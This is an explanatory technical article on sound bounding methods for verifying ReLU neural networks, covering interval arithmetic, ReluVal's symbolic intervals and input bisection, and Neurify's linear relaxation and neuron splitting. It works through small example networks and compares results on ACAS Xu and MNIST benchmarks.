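# Symbolic intervals and back-substitution in neural network verification: from ReluVal and Neurify to DeepPoly

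## The verification question and why plain interval bounds are too loose

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, not just the tested ones. A requirement might be that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel gets slightly lighter or darker, or that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path while another aircraft is directly ahead. Most verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, depend on bounds, which are lower and upper limits on each neuron's value over the whole region.

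Symbolic intervals and back-substitution are related ways to compute tight bounds with little computation. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, a verifier that carries linear expressions in the network's inputs from layer to layer. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron in terms of neurons in earlier layers, then substitutes backward until the bounds are in terms of the input. Both improve on interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s to track errors in digital computation.

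### Networks, regions and properties

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. A hidden neuron then passes its pre-activation through an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU is active when its pre-activation is positive, and returns it unchanged; it is inactive when the pre-activation is negative, and returns zero. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write layer i as

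z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input, W_i the matrix of weights, b_i the vector of biases and σ_i the activation function.

The verification question is whether every input in a given set leads to an output in a set of acceptable outputs. The input set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A common case is the L∞ ball of radius ε around a given input x⁰, which contains all inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x⁰ by at most ε. For an image, every pixel may get lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others.

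Most papers test robustness. A classifier has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output, so it is robust on a region if the output for one class k exceeds every other output at every point of the region. With r classes, this gives r − 1 separate claims of the form "output k minus output j is positive". A verifier can prove each claim by finding a lower bound on the difference that is above zero. Testing every input instead is infeasible. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 greyscale pixels, and Singh and colleagues calculate that allowing only two values per pixel already gives 2^784 possible images.

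A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when some input in the region violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violating input. An incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown". The usual approach in the field is sound but incomplete. It computes a set of outputs that is larger than the real set but certain to contain it. If every output in the larger set satisfies the property, the property is proved. If some do not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those outputs.

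### Interval arithmetic

The simplest sound method gives each neuron two concrete bounds, numbers l and u between which its value must lie, and computes them from the concrete bounds of the layer before. For a weighted sum, a positive weight takes the lower bound of its neuron into the lower bound of the sum, and a negative weight takes the upper bound:

l = b + Σ_k ( max(w_k, 0)·l_k + min(w_k, 0)·u_k )

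u = b + Σ_k ( max(w_k, 0)·u_k + min(w_k, 0)·l_k )

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. One pass from the input to the output computes all the bounds. It uses each weight once for the lower bound and once for the upper, so it takes about twice as much computation as running the network on a single input.

Wang and colleagues give a short proof that the resulting intervals are never too narrow. Let f be the network and F the same computation on intervals. If the input interval is a single point x, F returns exactly f(x). If one box lies inside another, F of the smaller box lies inside F of the larger. This property is called inclusion isotonicity, and F has it because weighted sums and ReLUs have it and composing them preserves it. Any point x in a box X is itself a box inside X, so f(x) lies in F(X). F(X) therefore contains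 every output the network can produce on X, but the proof does not limit how much else it contains.

### The dependency problem

Wang and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons to show why plain interval bounds are too loose. The input x is the distance to an approaching aircraft and lies in [4, 6]. The input y is the aircraft's angle of approach and lies in [1, 5]. The first hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and the second computes x + y. The output is a steering angle, equal to the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the task is to show that it stays below 20.

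Interval arithmetic puts the first hidden neuron in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11]. Both are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing. The output interval is [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]. Its upper bound exceeds 20, so the proof fails.

But the output cannot reach 22, because the first neuron equals 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second equals 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Subtracting the two expressions gives the exact output, (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. This ranges over [6, 16], so the property holds by a comfortable margin.

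Interval analysts call this the dependency problem. The two hidden neurons depend on the same inputs and rise and fall together, but interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and upper bound for each. This loses the connection between them, so the subtraction has to allow for every combination of their values. The network is linear on this region, so the ReLUs add none of the error, yet the computed interval has width 22 and the true range has width 10.

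### A network for comparing methods

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network small enough to work through by hand, and it makes a convenient yardstick for other methods as well. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. Pre-activations and ReLU outputs have separate names:

- First hidden layer: x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, followed by x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4).
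- Second hidden layer: x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6, followed by x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8).
- Output layer: x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10.

The property to verify is that x11 is greater than x12 for every input in the box. The middle column below shows the bounds from interval arithmetic, and the last column shows the values the network can actually take.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
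|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The property is true, since the difference is always at least 1. But the interval for the difference extends down to −1, so an interval-based verifier has to return "unknown".

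The interval bounds first become too loose at x7. For x7 to reach its upper bound of 4, x5 and x6 would both have to equal 2, but x5 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and x6 = 2 requires x2 = −1. When both ReLUs are active, x5 + x6 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is also at most 2.

This error does not matter for the property, which needs only a lower bound on the difference. The proof fails at the final subtraction, where the lower bound of −1 comes from taking x10 to be 0 in x11 and 2 in x12, although it is the same neuron in both. The difference is (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1, because x10 cancels. Since x9 cannot be negative, the difference is at least 1, which proves the property. A method could prove this by keeping the expressions for x11 and x12 until after the subtraction and only then substituting numbers.

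### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Keeping expressions is easy when every operation is linear, but ReLUs are not linear. Let l and u be the concrete bounds on a pre-activation. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active over the whole region and its output equals its input. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. In both cases a linear expression describes the ReLU exactly. The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, where l < 0 < u, which is active for some inputs in the region and may be inactive for others. In the small network, x3, x4 and x8 feed unstable ReLUs, while x7 feeds a stable one.

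The standard remedy is a relaxation: a set of linear bounds that encloses the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three. For a ReLU with pre-activation x and output y they are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The two lower bounds follow the two linear pieces of the ReLU, and the upper bound is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they form a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape containing the graph of the ReLU on that interval, so these are the best linear bounds for a single neuron considered alone. For x3, with l = −2 and u = 2, the upper bound is x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1. At x3 = 0, the triangle therefore allows any x5 from 0 to 1, although the network would output 0 for x5.

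The lower bounds hold for every x, but no straight line lies above the ReLU everywhere. A line needs a slope of at least 1 to stay above the ReLU on the far right, and any such line drops below zero somewhere on the left. A linear upper bound therefore exists only over a limited interval, so a verifier must know l and u before it can write the bound down.

Loose values of l and u enlarge the triangle. Its area is −l·u/2, so doubling both bounds makes it four times as large. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. A pre-activation that really ranges over [0.5, 3] needs no relaxation, but a verifier that computes the bounds [−1, 4] has to use a triangle for it. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because the triangle could then exclude values that the network takes, and the verifier would no longer be sound.

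A layer's relaxation depends on concrete bounds, which depend on the relaxations of earlier layers. Ehlers therefore starts with bounds from interval arithmetic. His verifier, Planet, combines the triangles of all neurons and the property under test into a linear program (LP), which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Planet solves the LP twice for every neuron to find its smallest and largest values, uses the results to build tighter triangles, and repeats until the bounds barely change. This recovers much of the precision lost by interval arithmetic, but every improved bound requires solving an LP that covers the whole network.

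### Solvers and intervals in early 2018

Exact methods go further and determine which unstable ReLUs are active. The best known at the start of 2018 was Reluplex, from Stanford University. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. A solver that tries both states of every ReLU may have to check up to 2^n cases for n ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. The search repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed.

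Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs. They also compared Reluplex with other solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours per property. Two general-purpose solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

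Harder properties took far longer. One required about 50 hours and more than half a million splits on a single network. Reluplex proved another on 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on the other four. These networks are tiny by the standards of image recognition, even in 2018. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

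Planet had the same difficulty with images. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Ehlers used it to prove in under two minutes that changing pixel intensities by up to 8%, with a border of the image held fixed, could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12%, the program reached its four-hour time limit.

Interval arithmetic could process such networks in a fraction of a second, but it failed to verify properties as easy as the one in the small network above. Some methods already offered a compromise between speed and precision. One of them, AI2, a verifier from ETH Zurich, handled larger networks than Reluplex by tracking geometric shapes more general than boxes, but Singh and colleagues judge those shapes either too computationally demanding for large networks or too imprecise.

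Good bounds also helped the exact solvers. Reluplex tightens its bounds as it searches, and Katz and colleagues found that after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often fixed the state of all the others.

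## ReluVal (2018): carrying linear bounds in the inputs

ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues at Columbia University, reduces the dependency problem by waiting longer to turn expressions into numbers. It uses symbolic interval propagation to give each neuron a lower and an upper bound, both linear expressions in the network's inputs. The paper calls these expressions equations. When the bounds are too loose to settle a property, ReluVal cuts the input box in half and analyses each half separately.

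### Propagating the equations

Let L and U be a neuron's lower and upper equations. In the first hidden layer they are identical before the ReLU, because the pre-activation is itself a linear expression in the inputs. In later layers, ReluVal combines the equations L_k and U_k of the preceding neurons according to the sign of each weight w_k:

L = b + Σ_k ( max(w_k, 0)·L_k + min(w_k, 0)·U_k )

U = b + Σ_k ( max(w_k, 0)·U_k + min(w_k, 0)·L_k )

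This is the interval rule with expressions in place of numbers, so terms can cancel. In the steering example, ReluVal subtracts the two hidden neurons' expressions before it computes any numbers, so it finds the exact output range.

Finding the smallest or largest value of an equation over a box takes one sum. If input i has midpoint c_i and half-width r_i, the expression a_0 + Σ a_i·x_i has the smallest value a_0 + Σ a_i·c_i − Σ |a_i|·r_i. Changing the last minus to a plus gives the largest. ReluVal uses these values to decide what happens at each ReLU:

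- If L is never negative on the box, the ReLU is active throughout, and ReluVal keeps both equations.
- If U is never positive on the box, the ReLU is inactive throughout, and ReluVal sets both equations to zero.
- Otherwise ReluVal treats the ReLU as unstable and sets L to zero. It keeps U only if the smallest value of U on the box is at least zero. If U can go negative, ReluVal replaces it with a constant, the largest value of U on the box.

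Liu and colleagues state this condition on U explicitly in their version of the algorithm. Soundness depends on it because the ReLU's output is never negative, so U would not be a valid upper bound wherever it is negative.

An unstable neuron in the first hidden layer cannot meet the condition, because its lower and upper equations, L and U, are identical. If L can be negative, U can be too. ReluVal therefore discards all information about how such a neuron depends on the inputs. It can keep an upper equation through an unstable ReLU only in later layers, where L and U may differ.

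Wang and colleagues show that the symbolic bounds always contain the true range and lie within the interval given by plain interval arithmetic. How much they improve on that interval depends on how many equations remain.

### The small network

In the two-input network from the previous section, both first-layer ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal replaces their outputs x5 and x6 with the constant bounds 0 and 2. Every later equation is then a constant, and all the bounds match those of plain interval arithmetic. The lower bound on x11 − x12 is still −1, so this pass cannot verify the property.

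Merging the subtraction into the output layer before the analysis would cancel x10 and prove the property, but plain intervals would then prove it too, so the symbolic equations contribute nothing here.

ReluVal's weakness is that it treats every unstable first-layer ReLU alike, even one that is almost stable. A pre-activation that ranges over [−0.01, 10] is active on nearly the whole box, yet ReluVal replaces its equation with the interval [0, 10]. ReluVal does well on the steering example because both hidden neurons are always positive. As the input region grows, more neurons become unstable, and the bounds get closer to those from plain interval arithmetic.

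### Bisecting the input box

When the bounds fail to prove a property on a box, ReluVal runs the network on a sample point, by default the middle of the box. If that point violates the property, it is a counterexample. If not, ReluVal splits the box in two by halving the range of one input, then repeats the analysis on each half. ReluVal has proved the property once it has done so for every remaining box, and it gives up after a preset number of iterations.

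Splitting each of the small network's two input intervals in half produces four boxes. The table gives the lower bound on x11 − x12 in each box, computed by treating the subtraction as one more linear step.

| x1 | x2 | Plain intervals | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | −1 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | 1 | 1 |

The equations make a difference in the top row, where x3 is never negative and x5 therefore keeps the equation x1 + x2. Since x4 is still unstable, x6 gets the constant bounds 0 and 1. This gives x8 the lower equation x1 + x2 − 1 and the upper equation x1 + x2. The ReLU on x8 is unstable because the lower equation can be negative, but it keeps the upper equation, which is never negative. Then x11 is at least x1 + x2 + 1 and x12 is at most x1 + x2, so the lower bound on x11 − x12 is exactly 1.

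In the two middle rows the lower bound is 0, which is not quite enough to prove that x11 is strictly greater than 0. Three more cuts, one in the second row and two in the third, complete the proof with seven boxes in total.

The number of boxes ReluVal needs depends on which input it cuts. ReluVal estimates each input's influence by bounding the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. A backward pass through the network multiplies the weights together and represents the slope of each ReLU by an interval: [1, 1] if active, [0, 0] if inactive and [0, 1] if unstable. ReluVal then multiplies each input's largest absolute gradient by the width of its range, and cuts the input with the highest product.

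The steering example shows why this helps. Its output is x + 2y, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], so the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y. With plain intervals, cutting y at 3 narrows the output range to [2, 20], which just meets the limit because the formal statement by Wang and colleagues counts 20 as safe. Cutting x at 5 leaves an upper bound of 21. A poor choice slows the analysis but cannot make the result unsound, because the two halves cover the original box.

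If the same gradient bounds show that the gradient for an input is always positive or always negative over the box, the output is monotone in that input and takes its extreme values at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then checks only those two end values and doesn't need to split the range. For a property that compares two outputs, the difference between them has to be monotone.

### Convergence and the number of inputs

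Wang and colleagues prove that enough cuts reduce the excess width to any desired level. Write w(X) for the width of a box X, and F for interval arithmetic on the network. F is Lipschitz continuous, which here means that some constant L_F satisfies

w(F(X)) ≤ L_F · w(X)

for every box X in the region. A ReLU never widens an interval, a weighted sum widens it by at most a fixed factor, and a finite chain of such steps has a finite constant.

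Suppose that each input's range is cut into N equal pieces. Every resulting box has an output interval no wider than L_F·w(X)/N, and that interval contains at least one value which the network really produces. The combined upper bound can therefore exceed the true maximum by at most L_F·w(X)/N, and the combined lower bound can fall short of the true minimum by the same amount. The total excess width is at most

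2·L_F·w(X)/N,

which approaches zero as N grows. If a property holds with some margin to spare, a finite number of cuts is enough to prove it. ReluVal's symbolic bounds are at least as tight as F, so the guarantee covers them too.

But N is the number of pieces per input, so covering a box with d inputs takes N^d smaller boxes. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues combines only the N boxes along the diagonal, where the i-th box uses the i-th piece of every input. The convergence result still holds once all N^d boxes are included, but their number grows exponentially with d. Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, and cutting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image in two gives 2^784.

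ReluVal cuts only the boxes that still lack a proof, starting with the most influential input, so when a few inputs dominate it can need far fewer than the N^d boxes of uniform cutting. In images, a few pixels rarely dominate. If all 784 pixels influence a neuron equally, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's interval by 1/1568, or about 0.06%. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) presents ReluVal's successor, Neurify, which for this reason refines hidden neurons instead of inputs.

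Wang and colleagues also expect faster convergence on networks that are stable under small input changes, since these have low Lipschitz constants. This does not follow directly, because the bound depends on the Lipschitz constant of the interval computation, which can be much larger than that of the network. In their own example, 2x − x, the function has slope 1, but interval arithmetic returns a range three times as wide as the input's.

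### Results on ACAS Xu

The main evaluation used the 45 aircraft-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex. Wang and colleagues checked 15 properties, ten from the Reluplex paper and five of their own, and report that ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. Individual results vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Speed-up |
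|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores highest | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| Nearby intruder: advise "strong left" | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| Distant, slower intruder: advise "clear of conflict" (new property) | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |

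The average speed-up over Reluplex depends on how it is calculated. Across the 15 properties, the median is 107 and the arithmetic mean is about 2,300, while the ratio of total running times is about 8.5. Four of the Reluplex times are timeouts, so the true ratios for those properties are higher. ReluVal was at least as fast on every property, but a single figure of 200 is a poor guide to the speed-up on another property.

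ReluVal proved the property in the top row in about four hours. Reluplex had not proved it after more than five days, though it timed out on only four of the networks.

Hardware may account for part of the difference in running time. ReluVal can check boxes independently, so it spreads them across processor cores and moves work between threads when some boxes need many more cuts than others. Wang and colleagues describe solvers such as Reluplex as hard to parallelise. The timings therefore compare the two systems as a user would run them, and do not isolate the benefit of symbolic bounds.

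ReluVal also rounds every computed bound outward, so that floating-point errors cannot make an interval too narrow. The comparison omits two networks for the property in the second row because rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

The same experiments tested how well ReluVal finds counterexamples. It found one in each of 40 cases with known violations. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a leading method that follows gradients from a starting input, found counterexamples in 24 of those cases when given 50 starting inputs and in 6 when given 10. ReluVal can also map where violations occur. With four of the five inputs fixed and the distance to the intruder allowed to vary, it proved a network safe for distances from 400 to about 6,402 and found violations throughout the rest of the range, up to 10,000. Such a map is feasible because only one input varies.

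To measure each component, Wang and colleagues started from plain intervals with bisection. Symbolic propagation reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by up to 49% and running time by up to 99.99%. Such a large reduction in time is plausible because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Using gradients to choose which input to bisect reduced average depth by about 11% and time by up to 96%, while the monotonicity shortcut reduced time by about 17%.

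According to the paper's introduction, symbolic intervals also cut the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. The introduction does not name the networks or regions used to calculate this figure, and the detailed results measure depth and time instead. The reduction depends strongly on the share of unstable neurons. For the small network, it is zero on the full box.

### Results on images

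The image experiment used an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 98.28% accuracy. For 1,000 random test images, Wang and colleagues let every pixel change by up to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, presumably in grey levels out of 255. ReluVal proved 956 images robust at radius 1 and 721 at radius 2. At larger radii, the share of images proved robust dropped quickly towards zero and timeouts became more common.

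The headline result is that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images against changes of up to 5. The 5,000 probably counts the same 1,000 images at five radii, so 39.4% would be the average success rate across those radii, not the rate at radius 5. On that reading, ReluVal produced 1,970 proofs, 1,677 of them at the two smallest radii. The experiment included no other verifier, so it shows that ReluVal could handle a network of this size but not whether it outperformed other verifiers. The images without a proof may or may not have been robust.

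Liu and colleagues later tested their own version of ReluVal on 150 MNIST properties. The properties covered three networks with up to six hidden layers and allowed pixel changes of 2% or 5% of the full range. ReluVal did not finish any of them within the limit of 2,500 seconds per property, nor did their versions of Reluplex and Planet. They wrote their code for readability rather than speed, so the original ReluVal program might have done better.

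A single pass without bisection is also slower with symbolic intervals than with plain ones. On a network with 784 inputs and ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, plain intervals took 97 microseconds and symbolic intervals took 135,000. On a random network with the same hidden layers but only one input, the times were 18 and 201 microseconds. Every symbolic bound has one coefficient per input, so the many inputs of an image make each pass slower as well as making bisection less effective.

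## Neurify (2018): relaxing unstable ReLUs instead of discarding their equations

Neurify, introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* by the same Columbia group as ReluVal, changes the two steps that limit ReluVal. Its symbolic linear relaxation keeps a scaled copy of an unstable neuron's equation instead of a constant, and its directed constraint refinement splits hidden neurons instead of inputs.

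### Scaling the equations

Take an unstable ReLU in the first hidden layer. Its pre-activation z is an exact linear expression in the inputs and ranges over [l, u]. Neurify bounds the output by two parallel lines:

u/(u − l)·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l)

The upper line is the top edge of Ehlers's triangle. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Since the slope is between 0 and 1, the lower line is below z when z is positive and below zero when z is negative, so it never exceeds the ReLU. Both bounds are still linear in the inputs, so terms can still cancel in later layers.

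The two lines are −l·u/(u − l) apart everywhere, and the paper proves that no other choice of line has a smaller maximum error. The relaxation therefore adds almost no error when a neuron is nearly stable. For the earlier example of a pre-activation in [−0.01, 10], the slope is about 0.999 and the lines are about 0.01 apart. However, the lower line goes below zero, which a ReLU's output never does. With l = −2 and u = 2, it reaches −1.

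In later layers, the lower equation L and upper equation U that bound a neuron's pre-activation value z may differ. If L ranges over [a, b] on the input box and U over [c, d], the neuron needs relaxing when a < 0 < d. Since ReLU(L) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(U), Neurify can bound the two outer terms separately.

The new lower equation depends on the sign of b. If b ≤ 0, L is never positive and ReLU(L) is zero. If b > 0, L crosses zero and Neurify scales it by b/(b − a). The new upper equation depends on c in the same way. If c ≥ 0, U is never negative and passes through unchanged. If c < 0, U crosses zero, so Neurify shifts it by −c and scales it by d/(d − c). This gives four cases:

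| Largest value of L | Smallest value of U | New lower equation | New upper equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 0 | c < 0 | 0 | d/(d − c)·(U − c) |
| b ≤ 0 | c ≥ 0 | 0 | U |
| b > 0 | c < 0 | b/(b − a)·L | d/(d − c)·(U − c) |
| b > 0 | c ≥ 0 | b/(b − a)·L | U |

The case table in the paper's appendix gives different conditions for three of these results. One of its rows leaves U unchanged when U can be negative, which would make the verifier unsound. This looks like a misprint, because the table above matches both the appendix's discussion of the case where both equations cross zero and the formulas that Liu and colleagues give for Neurify.

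### The small network

In the two-input network, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2], so the slope is 0.5 for each. Neurify puts x5 between 0.5·(x1 + x2) and 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, and x6 between 0.5·(x1 − x2) and 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. Adding and subtracting these equations gives the second layer:

- x7 lies between x1 and x1 + 2. The lower equation crosses zero and the upper one is never negative, so x9 lies between 0.5·x1 and x1 + 2.
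- x8 lies between x2 − 1 and x2 + 1. The lower equation is never positive and the upper one is never negative, so x10 lies between 0 and x2 + 1.

The table compares the resulting concrete bounds with the earlier ones.

| Quantity | Plain intervals and ReluVal | Neurify | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [−0.5, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
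| x11 | [1, 7] | [0.5, 6] | [1, 5] |
| x11 − x12, outputs bounded separately | [−1, 7] | [−1.5, 6] | [1, 3] |
| x11 − x12, folded into the last layer | [1, 5] | [0.5, 4] | [1, 3] |

Neurify improves the upper bounds but worsens the lower ones. x7 cannot be negative because it is the sum of two ReLU outputs, but its lower equation falls to −1, so Neurify relaxes a neuron that is actually stable. Liu and colleagues also point out that the relaxed bounds can extend outside ReluVal's, because the scaled lower equation can drop below zero.

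The last two rows show that the result depends on how the final subtraction is done. The test in the Neurify paper subtracts the upper equation of one output from the lower equation of the other. Here that gives (0.5·x1 + 1) − (x2 + 1) = 0.5·x1 − x2, which can be as low as −1.5, so the proof fails. Folding the subtraction into the last layer first leaves x9 + 1, which is at least 0.5·x1 + 1, so the smallest value is 0.5 and the property holds. Folding can never loosen the bound, because it lets the positive and negative weights on each neuron cancel before the analysis substitutes L or U.

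### Fast-Lin, a concurrent method

Weng, Zhang and colleagues presented a method called Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). It uses the same pair of parallel lines. According to *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021), the idea appeared first in Fast-Lin and later in Neurify, but the Neurify paper describes the two as concurrent. Weng and colleagues write that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had reached the same layer-by-layer bounds through linear programming theory.

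Fast-Lin multiplies the weight matrices and slopes together from the output back to the input, whereas Neurify carries two equations forward. Fast-Lin also uses one pair of concrete bounds per neuron, while Neurify uses separate ranges for L and U. In the small network, Fast-Lin bounds x7 by [−1, 3] and scales it by 0.75. The folded difference is then at least 0.75·x1 + 1, which has a minimum of 0.25. Neurify's minimum is 0.5, and either is enough for the proof.

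Fast-Lin searches for the largest radius it can certify around an input by trying a radius, computing the bounds and adjusting the radius up or down. On two MNIST classifiers with 20 neurons per layer, its average certified L∞ radii were 0.031 and 0.023. Reluplex found the exact radii to be 0.078 and 0.068, but took more than 10,000 times as long. Even on these tiny networks, a single pass with this relaxation certified only a third to two-fifths of the exact radius.

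### Splitting hidden neurons

Neurify's second technique recovers some of that loss. After propagating the equations, Neurify asks a linear-programming solver whether any input in the box could make the relaxed output difference negative. If none exists, the property holds. If one does, the solver returns it as a candidate counterexample, and Neurify runs it through the real network. A real violation ends the search. Otherwise the candidate came from the relaxation error, and Neurify refines the bounds:

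1. It ranks the unstable neurons by how strongly they influence the output, using bounds on the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron. ReluVal ranks inputs in a similar way.
2. It splits the top neuron into two cases, z > 0 and z ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each, so it needs no relaxation there.
3. It recomputes the equations for each case and calls the solver again, with the neuron's sign as an extra constraint on the inputs.
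4. It accepts a case as proved if the solver finds no solution. For any other case it tests the candidate on the network and, if that is a false alarm, splits another neuron.

Unlike Planet's linear programs, these have only the network's inputs as variables, because the equations have already eliminated the hidden neurons.

A poster for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* gives a small example. Two inputs x and y lie in [0, 1], the hidden neurons compute 2x − 3y and x + 4y, and the output f adds their ReLUs. The task is to show that f ≤ 5.5. Only the first neuron is unstable, with range [−3, 2]. ReluVal would replace its output with the constant 2 and bound f by 7. Symbolic linear relaxation gives f ≤ 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, which reaches 5.8, still above 5.5. Splitting the neuron into two cases proves the bound. Where 2x − 3y > 0, f is 3x + y, which is below 3.67. Where 2x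 − 3y ≤ 0, f is x + 4y, which is at most 5.

The two-input network from the earlier sections needs more splits if Neurify bounds the outputs separately. The first solver call can return x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, where the relaxed difference is −1.5. The real network outputs 1 and 0 at that point, so this is a false alarm. Splitting x3 raises the lower bound to −1 where x3 is positive and to −0.5 where it is not. Splitting x4 as well gives four cases, with a lower bound of 0 where both neurons are active and 1 in the other three. A bound of 0 still allows a tie between the outputs, although the test printed in the paper would accept it because it checks only for differences below zero. Splitting x8 in that case raises the bound to 1. The proof then has five cases, compared with ReluVal's seven boxes, but folding the subtraction into the last layer would have avoided all the splits.

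These figures assume that every concrete bound is recomputed over the part of the box that the split allows. A conference reviewer of *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* complained that the submitted paper left this step unclear. Liu and colleagues compute these bounds in their version of Neurify by solving small linear programs.

In later layers, if earlier neurons are still relaxed, z lies between the equations L and U, and its sign is no longer a single linear condition on the inputs. The Neurify paper writes a single equation for simplicity. Liu and colleagues instead split into three cases, where L and U are both non-negative, both non-positive, or L ≤ 0 ≤ U. When choosing which neuron to split, they also weight each neuron's gradient by the width of its range.

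### Exactness and the number of cases

Enough splits make the analysis exact. Suppose n neurons are unstable on the box and Neurify splits all of them. In each of the 2^n resulting cases, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the network is linear. The lower and upper equations then coincide at every neuron and introduce no error. Since the cases together cover the box, their combined output range is the true one. Given unlimited time, Neurify can therefore decide any property it can express this way.

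Thirty unstable neurons allow more than a billion cases. Neurify can finish with far fewer because it stops splitting a case as soon as the solver rules out a violation. Even so, its running time rose exponentially with the depth of the search tree over 37 ACAS Xu and 60 MNIST properties that it proved.

Neurify's search grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, whereas ReluVal's grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Neurify's approach therefore helps most when a network has many inputs and few ReLUs. The evaluation includes Android malware classifiers with 545,334 inputs and between 100 and 400 ReLUs, for which splitting inputs one at a time would be impractical.

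### Results on ACAS Xu

Neurify answered each of the 178 queries on the aircraft-avoidance networks within an hour, proving 141 and finding counterexamples for 37. The table shows the same five properties as the ReluVal comparison.

| Situation and required output | ReluVal (s) | Neurify (s) | Speed-up over ReluVal | Speed-up over Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 14,603 | 459 | 32 | over 967 |
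| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores highest | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7 | 7 |
| Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 47 | 1.5 | 31 | 148,872 |
| Nearby intruder: advise "strong left" | 15,640 | 921 | 17 | 126 |
| Distant, slower intruder: advise "clear of conflict" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 19,664 |

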